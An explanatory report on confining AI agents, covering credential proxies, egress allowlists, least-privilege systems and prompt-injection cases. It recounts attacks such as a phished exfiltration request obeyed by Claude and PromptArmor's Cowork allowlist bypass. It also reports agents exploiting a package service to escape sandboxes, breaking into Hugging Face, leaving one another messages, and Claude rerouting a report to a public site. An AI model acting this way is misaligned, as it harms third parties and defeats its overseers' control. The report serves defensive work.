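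Codex can also work while a Mac is locked, if the user enables this. It temporarily unlocks the machine, covers every display, and locks it again if anyone touches the keyboard or mouse. These measures keep a passer-by out of the user's accounts, but they don't stop a compromised agent from using them.

### A separate account on the same machine

An agent normally has all the authority of the account it runs in, so giving it a separate account can reduce what it inherits. Miller and colleagues mention that people sometimes create such accounts for particular programs. Microsoft has been testing separate accounts for agents in preview versions of Windows. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a standard account for agents and a contained workspace. The feature is off by default.

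In this workspace, the agent has its own desktop and only a limited view of the user's desktop, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). Windows Latest (2025) reported that the design should also keep agents out of places where Windows and its apps store credentials and internal data. Browsers normally keep cookies in such places, so a browser opened in the agent's account should start logged out, even while the bookkeeper's own browser is logged in to the bank.

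If the user consents, the agent can read and change files in the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. The per-agent setting covers all six together, so a user who shares an invoice in Documents also shares any payroll files kept there. The agent's account can also open any folder available to all users of the machine.

Once the bookkeeper logs the agent's browser in to the bank, the agent can do anything there that it could have done from the bookkeeper's own desktop. The separate account only keeps the agent from using logins that nobody deliberately gave it. Most people have many of these, so the separate account is still worthwhile.

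### A remote browser run by the provider

OpenAI's cloud browser runs on a computer at OpenAI and does not use the tabs, saved passwords or logins on the user's machine, so its screenshots can't show a payroll spreadsheet open on the user's desktop. When it launched in July 2026, the browser could open only public pages and could not sign in or make payments, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. A compromised agent could still misuse a public form, but it had no access to a logged-in account.

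On 25 August, OpenAI added sign-in to ChatGPT's cloud browser, which lets it do more office work but removes the restriction that protected accounts. According to OpenAI's revised *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a login persists across tasks until it expires. Notebookcheck adds that the browser keeps working after the user's own computer is off, and that users can sign it out by clearing its data in ChatGPT's settings. If the bookkeeper signs in to the bank on Monday and doesn't clear the data, the login may still be active when an injection occurs during an unrelated task on Thursday. By default, ChatGPT asks before opening a new site and again for each booking or payment.

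| Where the agent runs | Logins it starts with | What its screenshots can show |
|---|---|---|
| User's desktop, usual browser | Everything that browser is logged in to | Allowed apps; in Cowork, anything visible on the screen |
| User's desktop, separate browser | Only logins made in that browser | Pages in that browser, plus other apps if the user allows them |
| Separate Windows account | None from the user's browser | The agent's own desktop |
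| Provider's remote browser | None from the user's computer, but some from earlier tasks | Pages in the remote browser |

### Keeping passwords and keys away from the agent

An agent can use a credential without ever holding it. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, placed outside the sandbox. In the simplest case the credential is an API key, a string of characters that a program presents to a service in place of a password. The process works as follows:

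1. An engineer stores the key in the proxy and closes every other route from the sandbox to the network.
2. The agent sends a request without a key, for example for a list of unpaid invoices.
3. The proxy checks the destination against an allowlist and refuses the request if the destination is not on it.
4. The proxy adds the key and forwards the request to the service.
5. The service replies, and the proxy passes the reply to the agent.

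Encryption complicates step 4. Most web traffic is encrypted between the sender and the service, so a proxy in the middle can't read a request or add anything to it. One solution is a proxy that decrypts the traffic, adds the key and encrypts it again. The sandbox must then trust the proxy's security certificate, which somebody has to install and maintain. Alternatively, an engineer can give the agent a custom tool. When the agent calls it, a program outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request.

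Websites built for people usually take a password through a form, so a computer-use agent needs a different arrangement. In October 2025, AIChief described one from the password-manager company 1Password. When the agent reaches a login page, 1Password finds the right credential and asks the user to approve its use, for example with a fingerprint. It then sends the credential over an encrypted channel to its extension in the agent's browser, without ever exposing it to the model.

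Users can also type the password themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes an earlier product, since withdrawn, that paused at a login page, asked the user to take over the browser, and captured no screenshots until the user handed control back. The cloud browser instead uses a secure form that sends the username and password straight to the remote browser.

When the agent chooses the login page, the user has to be sure that the page is genuine. A compromised agent could open a copy of the bank's login page and ask the bookkeeper to sign in there. OpenAI therefore has a second model check each sign-in request and its destination for signs of phishing, and lets the user inspect the site's address before signing in.

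### Misusing an account without knowing its password

Hiding a credential from the agent limits what an attacker can steal. A stolen password works from any computer, possibly for months, and on any other site where its owner has reused it. Without the password, the attacker has to work through the agent while it is logged in.

However, the proxy adds its key to any request that its rules permit, including a payment to the wrong account. Anthropic also warns that an agent with broad permissions on an allowed site might use that site to send data out. A browser login also leaves a cookie in the agent's browser, which an attacker who gains access to the browser's files may be able to copy and use elsewhere. Keeping an API key in a proxy avoids this risk because no reusable credential has to enter the sandbox.

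An email account is especially dangerous to leave logged in because many services send password resets by email. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that searches for a restaurant and finds a malicious comment with instructions to get a password-reset code from the user's Gmail account and send it to a malicious website. An attacker could use such codes to take over accounts that the agent was never logged in to.

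Logged-out browsing removes this risk for tasks that need no account. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a logged-out mode in which the agent uses no existing cookies and logs in to an account only with the user's specific approval. OpenAI recommends this mode to limit what attackers can reach if they get past its other safeguards. The bookkeeper could use it to read the supplier's invoice page, which opens without a login. If the page contained hostile text, the agent would have no access to the mailbox or bank. The bookkeeper would then copy only the amount and account number into the payment step. The attacker may also have changed the account number, so the bookkeeper would need to check it against an earlier invoice.

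For work that requires an account, the agent can have its own. 1Password describes a customer who installed an agent on their main laptop, was alarmed by how much it could reach, and moved it to a separate computer. They gave it its own email address and password vault, as if it were a new employee. 1Password sells such vaults, but the approach does not depend on its product. If suppliers sent invoices to an address used only by the agent, an attacker who hid instructions in an invoice could not use the agent to find the bookkeeper's password resets in that inbox.

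Separate accounts also make records clearer. Microsoft wants people to be able to distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, and they can do that from a bank's records only if the agent and user have different logins.

### Secrets in screenshots, files and logs

An agent's screenshots can capture more than the task requires. A screenshot taken to find the "Pay" button might include a payroll spreadsheet behind the browser or a login code in a notification. An attacker could use prompt injection to instruct the agent to copy this information, and the provider may also store the image.

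OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, since withdrawn, kept screenshots in the conversation history until the user deleted the chat, and OpenAI then removed them from its systems within 90 days. A limited number of staff and contractors could view them, for example to investigate abuse. OpenAI advises Codex users to keep sensitive apps closed unless the task needs them. Taking over from the agent to type a password protects only the login, because screenshots resume when the agent does, and the account page may be on the screen by then.

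Folders can also contain credentials. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose them, and lists common file types that hold keys and passwords. An office folder might contain a spreadsheet of passwords.

A proxy that records whole requests after adding the key exposes the key to anyone who can read its log. The proxy should record each request before adding the key, or leave out the part that contains it.

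### Data minimisation in AgentSandbox

Closing windows and moving files are manual forms of data minimisation, which means giving a program only the information its task requires. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, propose a design called AgentSandbox that automates it. A persistent agent keeps the user's personal details and never deals with outside services. For each task, the design works as follows:

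1. The persistent agent gathers information relevant to the user's request.
2. A data minimiser removes anything the task does not need and gives the rest to a new, short-lived agent.
3. The short-lived agent deals with outside services through a firewall, which checks that messages in both directions follow set formats and rules.
4. A filter checks the result before the persistent agent receives it, and the system shuts the short-lived agent down.

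Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks for help planning a trip to Paris. A compromised hotel service tries to obtain the user's social security number, but the short-lived agent does not have it. A compromised flight search returns an instruction to pay an attacker $500. The minimiser does little to stop this, because the agent needs no extra personal data to obey. The design relies on the firewall to reject text that does not fit the expected format.

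The researchers tested AgentSandbox on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. The agents used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The attack was a planted message telling the agent to carry out a malicious job before the user's own. Averaged over the four areas, it succeeded 44.35% of the time against an undefended agent and 4.34% of the time against AgentSandbox. (The paper's text gives 58.84% for the undefended agent, but in its results that is the average share of tasks completed under attack.)

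AgentSandbox only slightly reduced the share of tasks completed when no attack was under way, from 83.81% to 82.00%. With a simpler defence, which removed the tools that a task did not seem to need, 8.90% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed only 71.24% of tasks. In banking, AgentSandbox reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 49.31% to 5.56%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 78.47% to 67.36%.

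These results are encouraging, but they come from an old model and a single form of attack, which the researchers did not adapt to the defence. The comparison tested the whole design at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from minimising data. The agents also worked through text tools rather than a screen. A firewall can check a flight search's reply against a fixed format, but an ordinary web page has no such format. A minimiser also cannot easily trim what a website displays. For example, a bank's page may show the balance and past payments even when the task does not need them.

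For the bookkeeper, a similar design could give the short-lived agent the invoice and the supplier's usual account number, but no payroll files. An injected instruction to send those files would fail because the agent wouldn't have them. The agent would still need a bank login, and it could still enter the attacker's account number.

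## Limits on network traffic and how permitted destinations leak data

Egress control limits where an environment can send data. It can stop a compromised agent from sending out files it has read, such as payroll records, even after an injection has succeeded and without anyone recognising the attack. But most useful agents need some outside connection, and Anthropic warns that any isolated environment that allows outgoing traffic can still leak whatever the agent can read.

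### Refusing by default

Engineers usually start with an environment that has no network connection and then add a single way out. In a container setup that Anthropic describes, an engineer starts the container with networking disabled, so any direct connection to another machine fails. The engineer then links it to an outside proxy through a socket, a local channel between programs. Like the proxy that adds API keys, this one checks each destination against an allowlist, and it can also log all traffic.

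Refusing connections by default is safer than blocking known malicious sites, because an attacker can register a new domain in minutes and no blocklist would include it yet.

Claude Code's sandbox uses this design for shell commands. When a command needs a domain that is not on the list, the proxy can ask the user for permission, according to Anthropic. The sandbox is off by default. Claude's own tool for fetching web pages ignores the list and follows separate permission rules, according to Anthropic's documentation. A company that wants one set of network limits therefore has to confine the whole program, as described earlier.

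### What the proxy can see in encrypted traffic

When traffic is encrypted, an ordinary proxy can see which site a program requests and how much data passes, but not the full URL or the contents. Anthropic's built-in proxy for Claude Code works this way and allows or blocks each connection based only on the requested hostname.

That name can be misleading. In domain fronting, a program asks the proxy to connect to a permitted site, then sends an encrypted request addressed to a different site on the same hosting network. Docker describes this weakness as inherent to proxying encrypted traffic.

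Encryption also makes finer rules harder to enforce. Codex's limited network mode allows request types meant for reading, such as GET, and refuses those that send or delete data, such as POST and DELETE. Vaughan (2026) notes in *Codex CLI Network Proxy* that encryption hides the request type from the proxy unless the proxy decrypts the traffic.

A decrypting proxy, like the one described earlier for adding API keys, can check the full address, the request type and the account the request uses. But every password and bank page passes through it in readable form, so anyone who breaks into the proxy can read them. An attacker can also have the agent encode a file before sending it, so that a search for account numbers in the outgoing traffic finds nothing.

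### The phished employee and the Cowork allowlist

In the February 2026 exercise, a researcher targeted a file of cloud credentials by tricking a colleague at Anthropic. The request read like routine setup instructions, but one step told the agent to encode the file's contents and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts, and Anthropic believes a human contractor would have complied too.

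Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have protected the credentials. A network rule could have refused the upload regardless of intent, and a file boundary could have kept the credentials out of reach. All 25 attempts used the same prompt, so another prompt might succeed less often. Blocking uploads by default would still have stopped every attempt, provided that the outside address was not on the allowlist.

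Outside researchers found a way past Claude Cowork's allowlist. Two days after Cowork's release as a research preview, the security firm PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which showed that hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The allowlist included Anthropic's API because Cowork cannot work without it, but that API accepts file uploads for any account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list. PromptArmor added that the underlying flaw was already known when Cowork launched.

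Anthropic now thinks of each entry on an allowlist as a capability grant. Permitting a domain gives the agent every function the domain offers, whether or not the task needs it. Anthropic fixed this problem in Cowork by adding a proxy that intercepts traffic to the API and accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. A request with someone else's key now fails, even though it goes to the same address.

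Anthropic runs the new proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's request. But an agent that took control of the virtual machine's operating system might be able to tamper with the proxy, which would be harder if the proxy ran outside the virtual machine.

An administrator drawing up an allowlist should therefore ask who could receive what the agent puts on each site. A site where only the company has an account is fairly safe. The code-hosting service GitHub is riskier, because anyone can open an account there and read what others post. Docker and Anthropic both mention it as a possible route for stolen data. An administrator may not be able to spot such a theft in the logs, because data sent through a permitted service looks like any other authorised request.

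### An internal service with wider reach than the sandbox

A permitted destination can also forward requests to places the sandbox cannot reach. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software from an internal package service, which connected to the internet to fetch packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents used previously unknown flaws in this service to make it send other requests on their behalf. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to their test.

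According to OpenAI's technical report, outbound controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet directly from its sandbox. The agent then went through the package service, which the sandbox was allowed to contact and which had much wider network access than the sandbox itself.

Some of the misuse did not require exploiting a flaw. Like Cowork's allowlist, the shared credentials that OpenAI gave the agents allowed more than intended. They were meant for downloading packages, but they also let the agents write files to the service. Agents that were meant to work alone used this access to leave messages for one another.

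OpenAI's first repair lasted only a few days. After the service failed in early July, engineers rebuilt it, removed the shared credentials from new workloads and blocked the weak points they knew about. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet by another route the next day. The responders had not yet grasped how significant the earlier internet access was. The rebuilt service still had its own internet connection, so one more flaw was enough to let agents back online.

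OpenAI has since barred high-risk workloads from accessing the internet, either directly or through another service. The one exception is a controlled service that supplies cached internet content for specific work. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads can still use. It now applies separate network controls at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster of computers, so that if one set fails, the other should still block access.

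These agents were unusually dangerous because their task was to exploit software and they ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products. In a later test, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's normal control software and system prompt could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. An office agent is therefore much less likely to attack a package service. But offices also have indirect paths to outside sites, and an agent can use some of them without breaking into anything. For example, a company's chat system may fetch a preview of any link posted in it, and so contact an outside site that the agent could not reach itself.

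### Evaluations that relied on one layer of defence

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found six, about 1 in 23,500, that made up the three incidents mentioned earlier. OpenAI's agents had exploited a flaw to get out, but in these runs Claude already had internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other about that access. According to the prompt, Claude had none, and neither company checked.

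In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In the second, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. The false statement about the network made matters worse because it led the models to treat real systems as part of the simulation. A working default-deny rule for network traffic would have prevented all three incidents, whether or not the models identified the targets as real.

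Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August, acknowledges that the company had "been largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Once that was wrong, no other control intervened. Anthropic has since added several checks:

- A classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, watches its internal cybersecurity tests in real time. If an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.
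- Outside partners should run cybersecurity tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model's own API, with the keys kept outside.
- Partners should verify this configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for ways out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Each prompt should give the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim about the environment may turn out to be false.

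Anthropic's computing clusters also now block outgoing traffic by default, as part of a security effort that began before the July disclosures.

The first two kinds of check are more useful together because they fail in different ways. A classifier can miss an escape attempt, and a network rule can contain a mistake that nobody notices. Anthropic ran automated monitors over recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to an external compromise. Such mistakes appear common enough to need their own routine check.

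The delay in finding the incidents is also a reason to monitor in real time. The office of US Representative Casar criticised Anthropic because the earliest incident, in April, had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic later conceded that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and it has since added tests for such behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured challenge.

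A small company testing its network rules should have the agent itself try to open a blocked site. In Claude Code, for instance, a command that the user types usually runs outside the sandbox, so it wouldn't show whether the sandbox blocks the agent.

### Why browser agents are harder to restrict

A coding agent may need only a few package sites, but nobody can list in advance every site that an agent comparing suppliers will need. Any page that agent opens could contain a prompt injection, and any page request could carry data out. An agent that can open any address can leak data without uploading a file, because it can add text after the site's name in the address, and the site's owner can read that text in the server's log. Forms can carry much more data than addresses.

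Chrome's Agent Origin Sets restrict Google's Gemini agent to sites related to the current task. An origin is roughly one website, identified by its protocol, domain name and port. For each task, a gating function decides which of the origins proposed by the agent's planner are relevant and sorts them into a read-only set and a read-writable set. The agent can read pages from both sets but can click and type only on read-writable origins. The model does not see sections of a page that come from any other origin. Dataconomy's *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents* (2025) quotes Google as saying that data available to the agent can pass only to the read-writable origins.

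Because Chrome creates separate sets for each session, the agent can still use much of the web over time. The protection depends on how well the gating function identifies relevant sites. SecurityWeek reports that Google does not expose the function to untrusted content and checks each new origin before the agent goes there, so a hostile page cannot directly influence the decision. The page might still influence it indirectly by leading the planner to propose a site that looks relevant.

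Codex's limited mode restricts the types of request an agent can send, while Chrome's read-only access restricts what the agent can do on a page. Codex's rule would be awkward in a browser because many websites use POST requests just to load their contents. Neither restriction by itself stops an agent from putting data in the address of a page it asks to read. According to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*, Chrome also checks addresses that the model generates against a list. This check would catch an address invented to carry data if the list contains whole addresses, but not if it contains only site names.

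Another option is to separate sensitive sites from untrusted ones. One browsing context, with its own cookies, is logged in to the bank and can open no other site. A second can open any site but has no files and, like the logged-out mode described earlier, no logins. The context that holds the secrets therefore cannot contact the attacker's site.

| Limit | What it stops | What can still leak | Main cost |
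|---|---|---|---|
| Domain limit | Sending data to unlisted sites | Anything the agent can post or upload on a listed site | The agent cannot open sites nobody foresaw |
| Read-only access | Submitting forms, sending messages and uploading files | Data in the address of a requested page | The agent cannot finish work that requires a form |
| Separate contexts | Using an injection on the open web to reach logged-in accounts | Whatever passes between the contexts | Two sessions to run, and results to carry across |

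If the same agent browses the open web and then uses a bank's site, any hostile text it read stays in its record of the task, even if the two contexts have separate cookies. Each context therefore needs its own agent, and only the necessary facts should pass between them. Anthropic sees a benefit in having one agent read untrusted pages and return structured facts to another, but warns that the second agent may trust those facts too much because they come from a fellow agent rather than an unknown source. A fixed format, such as one amount and one account number, leaves little room for an instruction.

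### Keeping the payroll files from leaving

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent can read the shared folder, including the payroll files, and the invoice page contains instructions to send the payroll files to an outside address. Without egress control, the agent can upload them to any site the attacker names. An allowlist of the mail service, the supplier's invoice site and the bank would block that upload. But the agent could still email the files, since the allowlist permits the mail service and the proxy can't detect who will receive the message.

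Making the mailbox read-only would prevent this, but the agent may have to click through the mailbox to find the invoice. Taking the mail service off the list of permitted destinations is simpler, and it removes the easiest way for data to leak. The bookkeeper can open the email and give the agent the link, which takes a few seconds.

The agent should have read-only access to the invoice site. The attacker has already added text to the site and might also be able to read what visitors submit, so submitting data through a form there could be as risky as sending it to an outside address. Even with read-only access, the agent could leak a few salaries by putting them in the address of a page it requests from the site. The agent still needs write access to the bank. The attacker can't collect files there, but a payment to the attacker's account could include a salary figure in its reference field.

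These last two routes are too narrow to move a whole folder of files conveniently, but leaking even one salary or one employee's bank details could be harmful. A domain list can't block either route, because both use sites that the task needs. The bookkeeper can protect the payroll data from both by keeping it in the separate folder suggested earlier, which the agent cannot open. In Cowork, a company's administrators can enforce this with a list of the folders that employees may connect. Keeping the files separate also keeps them from the agent's provider, which receives whatever the agent reads, even without an attack.

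## Least privilege: deciding what an agent may do for one task

Least privilege is the principle that a program or user should hold only the permissions its task requires. Keeping the payroll files in a folder that the agent cannot open is a simple example. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the principle its classic form in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), their paper expanded a 1974 article in which Saltzer listed five design principles he had seen used in Multics, an early computer system with many simultaneous users.

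Two other principles from the 1975 paper make least privilege enforceable. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses an action unless a rule permits it. Suppose a company instead lets its agent open everything except the payroll folder. If someone saves a copy of the payroll in Downloads, the agent can read it because no rule forbids it. If the rules list only what the agent may open, and Downloads is not on the list, the agent cannot read the copy.

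### Granted, needed and excess permissions

Let *G* be the set of actions an agent has permission to take, and *N* the set its task needs. The excess, *G* \ *N*, is the set of permitted actions the task doesn't need. Removing it doesn't stop the agent from finishing the task, and it leaves an attacker fewer actions to exploit. But if *G* lacks any action in *N*, the agent can't finish. Least privilege therefore aims for *G* = *N*, so that a compromised agent can take only the actions the task needs.

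How much this helps depends on how precisely the system describes each action. If *N* includes "make a payment", the attacker can pay any account. The system can refuse a payment to the attacker if the action in *N* is instead "pay 4,200 euros to the supplier's usual account, once". The permission the job requires also covers the attacker's payment only if the bank offers nothing narrower than a general permission to pay.

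Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, use a similar idea to define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires. They treat details such as the recipient as part of the action. But they also describe the minimal set as "oracle-defined", so the definition assumes a perfect answer that perhaps nobody has in advance. In practice somebody has to estimate *N*, which can block the task if the estimate is too low or give the agent more permissions than it needs if the estimate is too high.

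### Why agents strain the principle

People can make that estimate for an ordinary app by examining the program. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) compare agents with Android apps in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. An Android app performs a fixed set of tasks, its developer picks permissions from a list, and an analyst can read the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent starts with a request in ordinary language and works out the steps as it goes, so there is no fixed program to examine.

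In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. A least-privilege policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but block everything else in GitLab and in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written this policy before the user made the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change, but by then the agent's record of the task may contain text from strangers. Clearing the record before setting the new permissions would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

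An agent may also legitimately need more access partway through a task. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine that issue 745 depends on another issue, so the agent decides to read both to give a fuller answer. A prompt injection would also arrive as text on a page the agent had opened. Software that accepted every change of plan prompted by a page would give attackers any access they asked for, but refusing all such changes would make the agent much less useful.

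### Who sets the permissions, and when

| Who decides | When | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator, in a fixed profile | Before any task | The same limits apply whatever the agent reads | The profile has to cover many tasks, so it is too broad for most of them |
| The user, by switching tools on | At set-up, or when a need arises | Easy to understand | Each switch covers a whole tool, and people forget to turn it off |
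| A person, in a policy for one task | Before each task | Can fit the task closely | Slow to write and easy to get wrong |
| A model, in a draft policy | At the start of a task and during it | Fits the task without much human work | The model may ask for too much, or hostile text may mislead it |

A fixed profile, such as an administrator's list of folders that Cowork may open, can still make useful distinctions between levels of access. Anthropic observes that a company can use an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data.

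A user can inspect a tool installed on their own machine and keep using the same version, but Anthropic warns that a tool running on someone else's server can change its behaviour at any time after the user approves it, so the original decision may no longer be sound.

Companies can combine these methods by having a model draft a policy for each task within limits that an administrator has fixed. Progent, a system described by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), applies the fixed rules first and uses the task's policy only for cases they leave open. Because of this order, a drafted policy can't permit an action that the administrator has forbidden, but it also can't block one that the administrator has explicitly allowed. If a fixed rule allowed the agent to read all company files, the payroll would be readable during every task.

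### Progent: policies drafted by a model

Progent sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call the agent makes. Its policy is a list of rules, each of which names a tool and sets conditions on the details of the call. In slightly simplified notation, one rule allows messages on the workplace chat service Slack to a single recipient:

`allow send_slack_msg when to == "alice"`

Progent checks rules that forbid a call before rules that allow it, and it blocks any call that matches no rule. By default it then returns an explanation to the agent, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task. A language model drafts the policy and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email:

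1. The initial policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting messages. This expands the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent finds that the user's Slack name is alice. The model limits the posting rule to that name, and Progent applies the restriction automatically.
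4. One of the recent emails contains an injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to an outside address. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt.
5. The agent posts the summary as the user asked.

At step 4, the injection might also cause the model that drafts the policy to propose a rule that allows email. Progent checks for this with an SMT solver rather than a model. The solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all hold at once, searches for a call that the proposed policy allows and the current policy refuses. If such a call exists, the proposal is an expansion and waits for approval; otherwise, it is a narrowing. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink or stay the same between approvals, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

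On AgentDojo, the benchmark used earlier for AgentSandbox, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against an undefended agent and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many of its legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

These headline results provide little evidence about the solver's value, because the researchers had Progent approve every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. Most of the protection came from sensible drafting, and the initial policy alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have few decisions to make, but each could be difficult because the reviewer has to judge whether a new need comes from the task or from an attacker.

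The main tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the attack success rate was already lower without Progent, at 6.8%, and Progent reduced it to 0.5%. That is still a large proportional reduction, although there were fewer successful attacks left to prevent.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and because hostile text in a tool's results might cause an update to loosen the limits. Shi and colleagues' solver check prevents such loosening only if somebody refuses the expansion. Drafting can also fail when a harmful tool looks legitimate. On ASB, most of the drafted policies that failed allowed attack tools with names and descriptions similar to those of legitimate tools, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have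 told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

Progent's rules also can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. For example, a seller could trick a shopping agent into preferring the seller's product. Because the rules describe calls to named tools, they don't yet work for an agent that clicks on a screen.

### SEAgent: rules that depend on what the agent has read

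Progent checks the details of a tool call. SEAgent, proposed by Ji and colleagues, also checks where the information behind the call came from. They describe it as mandatory access control, in which programs and users cannot opt out of central rules. Each tool has labels, assigned in advance, that record what it acts on (local, external or physical), what it does (read, write or execute), how sensitive the action is, whether its results are private, and whether anyone has vetted those results.

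As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of how information has moved between users, agents and tools, and its rules block particular routes through the graph. One rule blocks moderately or highly sensitive changes after the agent has taken in unvetted outside content. Another blocks the email tool after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. SEAgent may therefore allow an email at the start of a task but block the same email after the agent has read payroll records.

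In tests by Ji and colleagues, SEAgent stopped every attack while completing about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an older design that isolates each tool, completed up to 34% fewer. The researchers wrote rules for the kinds of attack they had identified and then tested SEAgent on those kinds, so the result shows only that the rules work against known attacks. A company would still have to work out the right rules for its own tools and label the tools correctly.

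SEAgent also departs from fail-safe defaults by allowing any action that no rule covers. When a rule requires asking the user instead of refusing the action, the user can permanently allow the same pattern, so the control is not strictly mandatory either.

The rule about outside content would make SEAgent block payment of any invoice the agent had just read, because the invoice page is unvetted outside content and a payment is a sensitive change. The company could change the rule from "deny" to "ask", which would send each payment to the bookkeeper to decide. This is probably the right result for payments, but it also shows that tracking the flow of information does not establish whether a particular account number is correct.

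### PORTICO: permissions that end with the subtask

An agent may need a permission for only two minutes of an hour-long task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title term for a permission that remains available after the agent no longer needs it, and proposes a system named PORTICO to remove such permissions. PORTICO is for coding agents, but any agent that moves from one site or folder to another has the same problem.

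In the main example, an agent has to make a change that affects two program files. A written contract for the task gives it access to the first file from the start and lets it request the second. When the agent asks, PORTICO issues a handle, a reference that lets the agent use that file. The handle is a temporary version of the capability that Hardy preferred. Once the relevant tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the handle, and the agent can no longer use the file even if it remembers the file's name.

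PORTICO ends a permission only on evidence from a source it trusts, such as a test it ran itself or a decision by an authenticated person. The agent's claim that the work is complete has no effect. For the invoice, permission to pay should likewise end when the bank confirms the payment. Santos-Grueiro adds that a system handling several requests at once must check the permission again immediately before each request takes effect. Otherwise, if an agent submitted the same payment twice in quick succession, both might go through.

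Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. The two completed the tasks equally well. After the permissions should have ended, PORTICO refused all 10 attempts to reuse them, and the other version allowed all 10. In a separate check, PORTICO blocked all 6 forbidden writes, and the other version allowed all 6. These differences follow almost directly from the design, so they confirm that the mechanism works but don't show how often agents misuse old permissions in real work.

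In a more informative comparison on four test tasks, Santos-Grueiro kept the enforcement the same but showed the agent a broader menu of possible actions. The agent carried out no forbidden actions with either menu, but blocked attempts rose from 67 to 84 with the broader one. Hiding options an agent cannot use may therefore reduce wasted or risky attempts, although four tasks are too few to be sure. PORTICO also depends on its contract being correct. If a person mistakenly lists the payroll folder as available on request, PORTICO will grant access to it on those terms.

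### The three-condition rule

Writing a policy for every task is a lot of work, so some people use a quicker test and check whether an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

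Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from the same year, turns this into a limit. An agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Meta's last property is wider than Willison's because it also covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. If a task needs all three, Meta calls for supervision, such as a person's approval.

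Neither version makes every pair safe. Consider each pair in turn:

- **Untrusted content and the power to act, without private data.** Ji and colleagues tested a home assistant that could read messages from guests and open the front door. A guest's message could get the agent to open the door, and no private information had to leave the house. Meta's rule may catch this case if the door lock counts as a sensitive system, but Willison's is about stolen data.
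- **Private data and an outward channel, without untrusted content.** Inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic says that its automatic reviewer blocked the attempt. No attacker was involved.
- **Private data and untrusted content, without an outward channel.** The attacker can't receive the data, but an agent with write access could still destroy it. Even a read-only agent could be misled into reporting the wrong account number to the bookkeeper, who would then make the payment.

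The test is still useful for spotting a likely route for data theft, and a user can apply it in a few seconds. An agent that passes still needs limits on what it can damage, and its answers need checking.

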